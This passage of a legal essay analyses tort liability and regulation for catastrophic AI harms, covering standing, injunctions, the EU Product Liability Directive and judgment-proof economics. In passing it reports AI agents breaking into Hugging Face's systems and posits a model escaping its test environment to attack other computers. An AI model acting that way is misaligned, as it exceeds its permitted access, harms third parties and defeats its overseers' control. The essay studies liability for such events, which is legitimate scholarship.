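Some evidence from legislatures also suggests that extinction has not taken over the agenda. In 2025 California enacted a statute that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and it also enacted safety reporting duties for frontier developers. One state in one year is weak evidence, but recent liability proposals also emphasize suicides linked to chatbots.

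Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in a preprint that campaigns based on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, advocates of liability for catastrophes would gain more by talking about present victims than those victims stand to lose from attention to catastrophes.

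The distraction argument still gives scholars with limited time a fair reason to study today's injuries. Courts do not have to make that choice, because they consider catastrophic harm only if someone brings a case about it.

### Catastrophe belongs to regulators

The most serious reason for leaving advanced AI out is that liability is the wrong tool. Courts award damages after harm has occurred, but the worst harms need to be prevented. Van der Merwe and colleagues made a careful version of this argument on the legal website Lawfare in May 2024. They described tort law's role as important but "subsidiary" and wrote that, if forced to choose between the two, society should probably prefer administrative regulation.

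They argue, in part, that judges sometimes refuse to impose "enormous" liability because it seems unfair, and that a company cannot pay more than it has. They also observe that tort law is poorly suited to harms such as election interference.

A less familiar objection is that liability leaves each developer to decide whether its own model is safe enough to release. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the danger. The company with the lowest estimate will be the most eager to release, and it is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who has overvalued the prize. A regulator can require the same precautions from all five companies, whatever they believe about their own models.

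Weil replied on the same website that August, arguing that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them and that the natural remedy is to make them pay. For climate change, governments can do this with a tax, because they can measure a ton of carbon dioxide even though they cannot trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, nobody can measure how much danger a given decision at a company adds, but if an AI system hurts someone, the victim will often be able to trace the harm to that system and its developer.

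Weil also doubts that regulators would know what to require. They are good at making companies adopt established safety practices, but no one knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He sees no set of rules that would ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Weil would address the winner's curse by requiring insurance, so that someone more cautious than the developer has to approve the risk, though he admits that this is partly a form of ex ante regulation.

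The two sides are closer than Weil's title suggests. Van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law to continue after regulation arrives, partly because an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. They would also let victims use a breach of the regulations as evidence of negligence. Weil wants regulation for harms that liability cannot cover. If Meta published a model, Chinese companies learned from it, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, released a system that injured people because it was rushed, no court would hold Meta liable for the injuries. He therefore thinks some direct regulation of open-source releases may be warranted. In an Institute for Law & AI blog post, he adds that liability is a poor way to pay for safety research that benefits everyone.

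Weil disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues mainly about who is better informed, and when. Weil is right that a jury looking at an actual failure knows more than a regulator looking at a plan. That is an advantage when the harm costs $10 million, but when it kills a million people, the jury's information comes too late unless an earlier, smaller failure (a "warning shot") supplied it. On the worst scenarios, van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger argument, mainly because of Weil's own concession about warning shots.

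But leaving catastrophic risks to regulators makes sense only if there are regulators to handle them. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) counted three states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks, while Congress was still considering its options. ARI also reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models, using unspecified criteria. That is a kind of ex ante control, but it gives developers no standard to follow.

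The existing statutes are modest. California's requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, and *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts it with an earlier bill that would have made companies liable for harm. According to ARI, which campaigns for binding federal rules, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Lawfare describes several proposals from the summer of 2026 for a federal regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American brokers, but none had been adopted. If a legislature excluded catastrophic harm from liability now because it expected regulation to deal with it, it would be relying on regulation that mostly does not exist.

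### How Ramakrishnan changed his mind

Ramakrishnan has taken several positions on the choice between tort law and regulation in a little over two years. In May 2024 he and his two co-authors wrote that they would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. That September he argued in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", that detailed regulation might be premature because people's understanding of AI safety was nascent and "highly dangerous capabilities haven't yet emerged". He recommended building on the common law instead. California's governor vetoed the earlier liability bill the same month.

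By July 2025 he had cautiously returned to regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules that apply to a company based on, for example, its annual spending on AI research, so lawmakers would not have to know in advance which model was dangerous. The paper argues that the chief task of such regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. It lists possible duties, from disclosure to the intensive supervision that nuclear plants receive, without endorsing any of them.

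His 2026 article is much firmer. In a draft dated June 22, 2026 by The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's blog, he calls a robust regime of ex ante regulation "urgently required". In a footnote to the published version, he quotes his own op-ed and writes that, while understanding of AI safety is still nascent, "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging".

So the ignorance that made regulation seem premature in 2024 had become a reason for it in 2025. This is probably the best evidence that ignorance alone does not determine whether to regulate. It can justify waiting if waiting is safe and people will learn in the meantime, but once waiting looks dangerous, it is a reason to make the companies find out what is not yet known.

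Ramakrishnan gives another reason for urgency that does not depend on how capable the models are. A developer that investigates a danger and records its findings may create evidence for future plaintiffs, so the prospect of liability discourages it from investigating. This is especially harmful with frontier AI, because a few developers have most of the expertise needed to discover the risks. He concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Legislatures could respond by imposing extra damages when a developer failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or by making directors personally liable for a catastrophe if they had not hired independent investigators. He thinks both ideas are worth exploring but doubts they would be enough.

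He and his co-authors had already described this incentive in May 2024, so his later urgency seems to come more from the new capabilities than from a new argument about tort law. His change of mind illustrates how quickly a "not yet" reason can become outdated, though it doesn't prove that the capabilities are dangerous. By his own account, his reason lasted less than two years. He could correct it in a footnote, but a legislature that had written the same assumption into a statute would have had to repeal it.

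## How do courts treat a harm that has not happened yet?

Courts would reject most claims about harm that has not happened yet, even if scholars and legislatures left nothing out. Suppose a company releases a model that, according to its own tests, could help a terrorist make a deadly pathogen. A worried woman in another city could sue before anyone has misused the model, after the police have stopped a plot that relied on it, or after an attack has killed thousands. Her chances of winning are very different in these three cases, even though the company was equally careful in each.

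### Before any harm

Someone who fears an attack cannot claim damages before it happens, because negligence requires an injury. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) gives the example of a person who drives carelessly all day without hitting anyone, and so has invaded nobody's legal rights. Before an attack, the potential victim has to ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

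In a federal court she must first prove standing, which means showing that she has an injury, that the defendant's conduct causes it, and that a ruling in her favor would probably remedy it. A future injury can count, but in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) the Supreme Court said it must be "certainly impending", or at least a substantial risk, and refused to rely on a long chain of possibilities. The harm she fears depends on such a chain, because someone would have to want to commit the attack, choose this model, get past its safeguards, succeed in the laboratory, and release the pathogen where it will reach her. Federal courts also turn away disputes that are not "ripe" because they depend on events that may never occur.

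A low probability of harm does not always defeat standing. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide, although the rule raised each member's lifetime risk of skin cancer by only about 1 in 200,000 on the lower estimate. The group had nearly half a million members, so a few of them would probably fall ill. Mank (2011) considers what a 2009 Supreme Court decision, *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, means for that ruling. Even if the 2006 ruling is still good law, it offers little help to a plaintiff who fears dying in an AI-assisted attack, because scientists could calculate the cancer risk from existing data and nobody can calculate hers.

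### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In the best-known attempt to prevent a speculative catastrophe through the courts, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that belongs to CERN, a European research organization. They alleged that its collisions could destroy the Earth by turning it into a "strangelet" (an exotic form of matter), creating a small black hole, or setting off a runaway reaction involving magnetic monopoles. CERN's safety report found no basis for concern.

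Sancho and Wagner relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" in advance. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because the American role was too small to count as a major federal action. Federal agencies had contributed $531 million, less than 10 percent of the construction cost, and the United States was only a nonvoting observer on CERN's council. The judge did not decide whether the collider was dangerous or whether the plaintiffs had standing. She acknowledged that the safety debate concerned more than just physicists, but said Congress had not passed the Act to bring that debate into federal court.

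The government had also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing. According to Ashley Tan, it claimed that Sancho's injury was not personal to him, because the collider could affect him only by destroying the whole world. If courts accepted this argument, no one could sue over a danger to the whole world.

The Ninth Circuit, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), found that Wagner lacked standing, though it did not adopt that argument. It said he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. It added that CERN built and ran the collider, so an American agency's failure to write an environmental report would not cause the Earth's destruction. A ruling also could not help Wagner, because he had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

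The appeals court's three-page decision is not binding precedent. Its last two reasons would not protect an American AI company, because a plaintiff can easily serve the company with a lawsuit and the company can obey a court order. The trial court's reason would not apply either, because the environmental statute covers federal agencies, not private developers. An AI company could still argue that the plaintiff's fear is speculative, which is enough on its own to end a federal case if the court agrees.

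The same trial court has since considered a similar suit about AI. Tamlyn Hunt, who had no lawyer, asked it to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted certain safety measures. Hunt claimed a personal stake based on expertise in AI safety. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that Hunt lacked standing and granted OpenAI's motion to dismiss, but allowed Hunt to rewrite four of the five claims. Hunt did so, and Mealey's reported in *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) that the judge then ordered OpenAI to answer a new request for an injunction.

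Judges examine hypothetical attacks when a statute requires it. ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012) summarizes a challenge to a planned biological laboratory in California. The Ninth Circuit reviewed the government's assessment of two risks, a terrorist attack on the building and an insider stealing a pathogen. It ruled for the government after finding that officials had taken a "hard look" at the danger. A legislature could require AI developers to make similar assessments and let the public challenge them. Judges would then review the developers' estimates of the risk instead of making their own.

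### A tiny probability of an enormous loss

Johnson, a law professor, wrote about the collider because jurisdictional problems had kept courts from ruling on the merits. He argues that judges can forbid conduct simply because it is unreasonably dangerous, although they rarely do. Other laws usually make such an order unnecessary. For example, people call the police if a drunken neighbor fires guns in his front yard.

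His best precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946). A coal company's mining threatened to cause a landslide onto a railroad in Kentucky. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because a slide would kill someone only if it came at exactly the wrong moment. The appeals court reversed the decision, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

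Taken literally, that principle would forbid driving. The railroad's case was much stronger than the worried woman's would be, because expert witnesses could testify about a particular mountain and trains ran below it. She would have to persuade a judge that an unknown person will misuse the model in a way nobody has managed before.

She would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until the trial is over. Under one version of the test, a plaintiff has to raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardship tips "sharply" in her favor. Johnson observes that the end of the world outweighs any hardship to physicists, so the ruling depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge with perhaps ten days to prepare cannot check the physics. But the Supreme Court had already made the federal test stricter in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*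 (2008), which requires irreparable harm to be likely, not just possible. An attack with a 1 percent chance of happening would seem to fail that test no matter how many people it might kill.

Johnson also doubts that cost-benefit analysis can settle such a case. If extinction is an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, and no benefit could justify the experiment. Richard Posner, a federal judge, had used a finite loss in his analysis of an older collider on Long Island. He put its benefits at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion and the loss from extinction at $500 trillion. With a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over ten years, the expected loss from extinction was $500 million, which gave the collider a net loss of $100 million.

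Johnson then changed two of the guesses, raising the benefits to $3.0 billion and reducing the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. These changes gave the collider a net benefit of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the loss to allow for future generations, but restoring it still leaves a net benefit of about $950 million. He also shows that defensible values for the loss can vary widely. The last column below applies Posner's one-in-a-million probability to each value.

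| How to value human extinction | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's estimate, from $50,000 a life | $500 trillion | $500 million |
| $5 million a life, counting only people alive now | $30 quadrillion | $30 billion |
| $129,000 for each year of life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable | $3.87 septillion | $3.87 quintillion |
| Common-law damages if everyone dies instantly | $0 | $0 |

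The last row follows from the common law rule that courts award no damages for death itself. Statutes let surviving relatives sue, but after human extinction there would be no surviving relatives to do so.

The problem is less severe for a mass-casualty attack, because the loss is finite. A million deaths at $5 million each come to $5 trillion, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of that loss has an expected cost of $500 million. Nobody knows whether 1 in 10,000 is the right figure, but if the true probability is twice as high, the expected cost only doubles.

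Johnson proposes that judges examine the people who made the safety assessment. A judge may not be able to check their physics but can ask whether they are independent, whether their theories keep changing, and whether dissent would harm their careers. He points out that every major paper defending the colliders' safety came from people who had ties to the laboratories or a stake in the experiments. He says a drug company that relied on a panel with similar conflicts of interest would cause an enormous scandal.

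Many AI insiders are alarmed about the technology. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 25 percent, according to the CBS News article *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Florida's lawyers have quoted Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Under Johnson's approach, such statements deserve more weight than CERN's assurances because they could cost the speakers' companies a great deal of money. But Calo suspects that talk of extinction benefits the industry, which is a reason to discount the statements somewhat.

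### Suits in state courts

State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, which may be why several recent plaintiffs have sued there. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, OpenAI had tried to move the underlying lawsuit to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

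In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to halt the development of more advanced models. They allege unfair business practices that create a public nuisance. Their suit relies on both past incidents and potential future harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Public nuisance law concerns rights that the whole community shares, so it suits a danger to everyone. But private plaintiffs can sue under California's unfair competition statute only if they have lost money or property, so fear of a catastrophe is not enough.

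Attorneys general do not have that problem, but OpenAI could presumably avoid a Florida injunction by training its models elsewhere. Tom's Hardware notes that the statute behind Florida's motion authorizes injunctions "effective throughout the state". The judge had not yet ruled on the motion when the nonprofits sued.

A court can act within days when the danger is specific. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a woman who sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger. The following week, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing. The order protected a known person from a specific threat, and OpenAI lost only one user. An order against all further AI development would cost the defendants billions of dollars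 to protect people whom nobody can yet identify.

### After a near miss

Suppose the police now arrest a man who has used the model to plan an attack but has not yet made the pathogen. The woman can show that someone wanted to commit the attack, chose this model and got past its safeguards. She still has to show that this will probably happen again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man police had choked could not get an injunction against chokeholds because he had not shown that they were likely to choke him again.

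Actual damage may not be enough to win an injunction either. In *Brennan v. Gellick*, a New York case from 1892 that Johnson discusses, blasting had already done considerable damage to the plaintiff's property. The court still refused to stop the blasting because he lacked "adequate cause to fear irreparable injury", and invited him to return with more evidence. An AI company can also weaken the case for an injunction by fixing the flaw or pausing its work. OpenAI had already paused the training of its most capable models when Florida filed its motion, although the company alone would decide when to resume.

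A near miss can support a claim for damages if someone has suffered a loss. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, for example, Hugging Face presumably had to pay for an investigation and repairs. It could not recover anything for the worse attack that the agents might have carried out, because courts do not award speculative damages and require plaintiffs to prove their losses with reasonable certainty.

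Compensation for a near miss therefore does not reflect how bad it could have been. A failure that came close to killing a million people may cost the developer no more than one that could only have crashed a website. The near miss matters more as evidence in later cases, because the developer can no longer claim it had no warning.

### After the attack

Once the attack has happened, standing is easy to establish. If the woman's husband is among the dead, she has a real injury and can sue for damages. She must still show that his death falls within the scope of the risk the developer carelessly created. If the developer's mistake was failing to test whether the model would help someone make biological weapons, deaths from a pathogen are within that scope, but a bank fraud committed by the same terrorist with the same model probably is not.

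The company's own warnings would help the plaintiff. A developer that had published a finding like OpenAI's June 2026 report on biological threats could hardly claim that a biological attack was unforeseeable. A general remark, such as Sam Altman's in 2015 that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", is much weaker evidence because it does not identify a danger that a particular precaution would have reduced.

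The same published finding would have helped her little before the attack, because to get an injunction she needed to show that the danger was imminent and threatened her personally. To prove foreseeability after the attack, she only has to show that a reasonable company would have guarded against this type of harm. But foreseeability alone does not prove carelessness, so a company that published its findings and then installed strong safeguards might still win.

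Foreseeability is harder to judge when a model causes the harm itself. Experts have predicted for years that alignment failures will occur, in which an AI system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it, but nobody can predict exactly what a particular system will do. Whether a harm was foreseeable therefore depends on how generally a court describes the risk. Lior thinks courts should describe it broadly, since companies know about the problem and sell the technology anyway. Otherwise, she argues, companies could use the alignment problem to escape liability altogether. But if "an AI system might do something harmful" is specific enough, the foreseeability requirement would exclude almost no injuries. A description such as "the model might break out of its test environment and attack other computers" seems a reasonable compromise.

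Lior also writes that legal scholars working on AI liability have "largely sidestepped" causation, because it is hard to tell whether AI caused an accident. The widow has to prove that the terrorist used this company's model, and that without it the attack would have failed or killed fewer people.

Chat logs might prove the first point. Prosecutors in Florida reviewed the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of shooting people at Florida State University, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). But if the terrorist ran an openly published model on his own computer, the developer would have no logs.

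The second point is harder to prove. The company will argue that he could have learned the same things from textbooks or a rival's model. After the university shooting, OpenAI called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool and denied responsibility, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. The best evidence would be an experiment comparing what novices achieve with and without the model, and the developer is the party most likely to have run one. But an experiment would show only the model's average effect, so it couldn't establish what this man would have done without it.

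Lior proposes market share liability. California's Supreme Court introduced it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about women who developed cancer many years after their mothers took the drug DES while pregnant with them. The women could not identify which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court allowed them to sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay in proportion to its market share. Lior thinks this could work for AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and their systems are similar.

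Courts have been reluctant to extend market-share liability beyond DES, and their reluctance seems justified for frontier AI. DES pills were interchangeable, but AI models have different safeguards. A company with 40 percent of the market would pay 40 percent of the damages even if its model would have refused to help the terrorist. The doctrine also addresses only which company's model he used, so the plaintiff would still have to prove that AI made a difference.

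### The European rule on undiscoverable defects

European law will soon make some of this easier to prove. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software and AI. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*), but only for actual damage, so it would not help the woman before an attack. After an attack, a court may presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity would make either excessively difficult to prove. The separate AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, so national law still largely governs claims that depend on fault.

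The Directive gives victims three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their right to compensation also expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* lists this longer period among the new rules. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, which will matter for AI systems because developers change them often. But if a company stopped updating a model and it caused a disaster in its eleventh year, most victims would be too late to sue.

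Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the Directive into national law. It will apply to products that reach the market after December 8, a date the EU corrected from December 9, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

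The development risk defense is the part of the Directive most relevant to speculative harm. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. A developer that had published a warning about biological weapons would find this very hard to prove after a biological attack. The defense would be more useful after an unprecedented alignment failure. The developer would argue that nobody could have discovered this particular flaw, and the victims would reply that everyone knew such systems might be misaligned. The court would then have to decide how generally to describe the defect.

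The Directive lets member states depart from this defense by keeping existing rules that hold manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects or, under certain conditions, introducing new ones for specific categories of products. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defense, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. If an AI system caused a disaster because of a flaw that nobody could have found, victims could win compensation under Finland's rules but not under Germany's.

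## What happens to deterrence when a developer cannot pay for the worst harm?

Victims who win in court can collect only what the developer and its insurers have, which may be a small fraction of the damages after a large enough disaster. The shortfall also weakens deterrence, because the developer has no financial reason to avoid damages it will never pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, since he loses everything either way. The same applies to companies when the harm is large enough. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets plans a nuclear plant that could cause billions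 of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely.

Let *x* be the cost of precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *L* the harm and *y* the company's assets. The best level of precaution for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)L*. Under strict liability, a company that can pay for the harm minimizes the same sum. A company that cannot pay minimizes *x* + *p(x)y* instead, so it spends too little on precautions. If it has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of harm, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $2 billion to society but only $50 million to the company.

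Negligence gives a company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing. Under strict liability, care only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay. Shavell proves that companies therefore need fewer assets before they take proper care under negligence than under strict liability. But a company with few enough assets does better by ignoring the standard of care and risking what it has. It then takes only as much care as it would under strict liability.

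Limited assets weaken a developer's incentive to make a ruinous disaster less likely, and they eliminate the incentive to make it smaller if even the smaller disaster would ruin the company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, but a cautious release could destroy $1 trillion of property and a more profitable release could destroy $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the cautious release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. A developer in this position would also have little reason to pay for a reliable way to shut a model down after something has gone wrong.

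### Three safety regimes

In a footnote, Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion of harm if the developer does nothing. The developer can adopt a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime, each safer and more expensive than the last. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence law gives the developer a "significant rational incentive" to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, and that its strength depends on how closely courts track the reductions in risk.

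Ramakrishnan does not calculate the developer's cost for each choice, so the arithmetic below is not his. It assumes that the developer cares only about its expected costs, has no insurance, has exactly $5 billion to lose, and always has to pay when it is liable. Society's total cost is the price of the precautions plus the expected harm.

| Safety regime | Price | Risk of the harm | Society's total cost | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
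|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Upgrading from basic to comprehensive would cost the developer another $190 million and reduce its expected liability by only $45 million, although the upgrade would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm to other people.

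Now suppose the rule is negligence, so a developer who meets the court's standard of care pays no damages. If the court requires the advanced regime, complying costs $50 million. The developer's best alternative, adopting the basic regime and accepting liability, has an expected cost of $60 million, so it complies. This supports Ramakrishnan's claim, because strict liability would have left the risk twice as high.

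If the court requires the comprehensive regime, complying costs the developer $200 million. Adopting the basic regime instead still costs $60 million, so the developer ignores the standard. Changing the burden of proof would not help, because even a developer that took no precautions and was certain to lose in court would have an expected loss of only $100 million, less than the cost of complying. An incentive too weak to change the developer's decision does not make the public safer, though Ramakrishnan could reply that it is still an incentive. In his example, negligence liability encourages the developer to adopt the advanced regime, but can get it to adopt the comprehensive one only if it has more than $5 billion to lose.

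### A stricter standard can increase the risk

A court that applied the Hand test correctly would require the comprehensive regime, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced regime and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. But the developer would then fall back on the basic regime, leaving a 1 percent risk. That is twice the 0.5 percent risk that would remain if the court mistakenly required only the advanced regime, because the developer would comply with that standard.

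The court could avoid this by setting a lower standard for poorer companies, but it would be hard to tell victims that a company may be less careful because it cannot afford to compensate them. If the court lowered the standard for everyone, a richer developer that would have met the higher standard could also stop at the advanced regime.

The next table shows how much the developer would need to have at stake before it chose each regime. The negligence column assumes the court requires that regime.

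| Safety regime | Minimum assets under strict liability | Minimum assets under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Advanced | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Comprehensive | $37.5 billion | $30 billion |

The negligence figure is lower in every row, as Shavell's proof implies. A developer will take the right precautions if it has enough at stake to make the next precaution worth buying, even if it could not pay for the whole catastrophe. In this example, less than a fifth of the $200 billion harm is enough under either rule.

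Real juries are less predictable than this. If the developer is sure to lose when it stops at the basic regime but might win when it adopts the advanced one, it will adopt the advanced regime only if its chance of still losing is below 40 percent.

That figure creates a problem for another of Ramakrishnan's proposals. When a model malfunctions egregiously, he would let the jury infer negligence from the malfunction, or even make the developer prove it was careful. He accepts that this might leave the developer only a small chance of escaping liability, but he thinks that chance would preserve some incentive to take care. If the chance is 20 percent, the advanced regime has an expected cost of $70 million, so the developer goes back to the basic regime at $60 million. The proposal would help victims of ordinary malfunctions, who can collect damages, but for ruinous malfunctions it could give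 up much of negligence's advantage over strict liability.

The advantage of negligence also depends on whether precautions take effort or money. Shavell assumed they take effort, to keep his analysis simple. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that if precautions cost money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence.

Money a company spends on precautions is no longer available to compensate victims, so a company that might go bankrupt gets a slight discount on precautions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this discount matters less when accidents are rare. In Ramakrishnan's example, the discount changes the developer's expected costs by less than $300,000 and does not change its choices. Negligence does better than strict liability in that example, but MacMinn's result is a good reason not to generalize from it.

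Ramakrishnan also thinks the choice of rule affects who has influence inside a company. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell the chief executive that following best practices would give the company some protection from ruin. Under strict liability, the company pays no matter how careful it was, so the lawyer has no such argument, and businesspeople and programmers who worry less about risk may make more of the decisions. This is plausible, though he offers no evidence.

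### Reasons not to investigate

Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating their models applies to harms of any size. Companies also have a reason to investigate, because they can use their records to show that they were careful. But he says the same pattern appears in lawsuits over toxic substances. In other industries, regulators counter this disincentive. For example, federal agencies can make chemical companies test their products and can investigate carmakers. AI developers face much weaker duties.

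How a developer releases a model also affects the evidence. A developer has no logs of what people do with a model they have downloaded, so it is harder to prove that the model caused a harm. This gives the developer a reason to make its model downloadable, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, it has to weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release careless, which it doesn't have to consider under strict liability.

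Strict liability makes evidence of carelessness less important, because the plaintiff can win without it. But juries still consider such evidence when they award punitive damages or compensation for pain, so Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to be a partial solution at most.

Punitive damages matter less for the worst harms because they cannot take more from a company that is already bankrupt. But the developer may still fear evidence that would raise the standard of care. Suppose the developer in the example has adopted the advanced regime, as the court requires, and could study whether the comprehensive regime works. If the study showed that it does, courts might require the comprehensive regime. The developer would ignore the new standard, and its expected cost would rise from $50 million to $60 million. It would therefore pay up to $10 million to avoid finding out, although adopting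 the comprehensive regime would save society $650 million.

### Gambling on survival

A company that has already caused a ruinous harm may become more reckless. It can keep operating for years before the final judgment, and Ramakrishnan points out that it may take further risks during that time to try to earn enough to survive. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose a developer with $5 billion has caused $20 billion of harm and is sure to lose in court. It could rush out a new model that has a 10 percent chance of earning $25 billion and a 90 percent chance of earning nothing and causing another $10 billion of harm. If the gamble succeeds, the owners have $10 billion left after paying the first victims. If it fails, they lose the company, as they would have without the gamble. The gamble is therefore worth an expected $1 billion to them, but its expected cost to society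 is $6.5 billion. A company that could pay for all the harm would bear that cost itself, so it would refuse the gamble.

A negligence rule may help a little here. The company has some chance of winning the first case, so it has more to lose, and it might worry that reckless behavior in the meantime would turn the jury against it. But Ramakrishnan thinks any exposure to liability will tend to encourage such recklessness. He is especially concerned because frontier developers are already racing to build vastly superhuman AI, and one in financial distress might race faster.

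Nobody has shown that a frontier developer has gambled this way. The argument also holds only if investors or lenders keep funding the company while it awaits a ruinous judgment. Some would presumably refuse, though a company with a promising new model might find others.

### Remedies that reach beyond the company's assets

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could allow extra damages and personal liability for directors when a developer fails to investigate. He would also consider both after a catastrophe if the developer skipped a precaution that a comparable developer was using and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster.

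Extra damages deter a developer only if it can pay them. The developer in the example loses $5 billion whether the court orders it to pay $200 billion or $600 billion. Extra damages could still be useful after smaller accidents, because a developer that investigates to avoid paying them may also learn about larger dangers.

Personal liability is more promising for catastrophes. The directors' wealth would hardly help the victims of a $200 billion disaster, but the directors would be afraid of losing it. If courts compared a developer with its competitors, they would not have to work out for themselves which precautions are feasible. But developers would then have a reason to hope that no competitor adopts an expensive precaution.

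Shavell's list of remedies only partly overlaps with Ramakrishnan's. Courts can hold a parent company liable for harm its subsidiary causes, which helps if the parent has put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets. The threat of prison can deter people who have no money to lose, though imprisonment is costly for society.

A regulator can also require precautions before the activity starts. In Ramakrishnan's example, it could order the comprehensive regime, and the developer could afford the $200 million. But Shavell notes that the regulator has to know what to require. A company that obeys also pays nothing for the remaining risk, which here is another $200 million of expected harm. Compulsory insurance could make it pay for that risk in advance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such insurance tends to improve care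 if insurers can observe how careful the company is and to weaken it if they cannot.

### What else the owners and managers could lose

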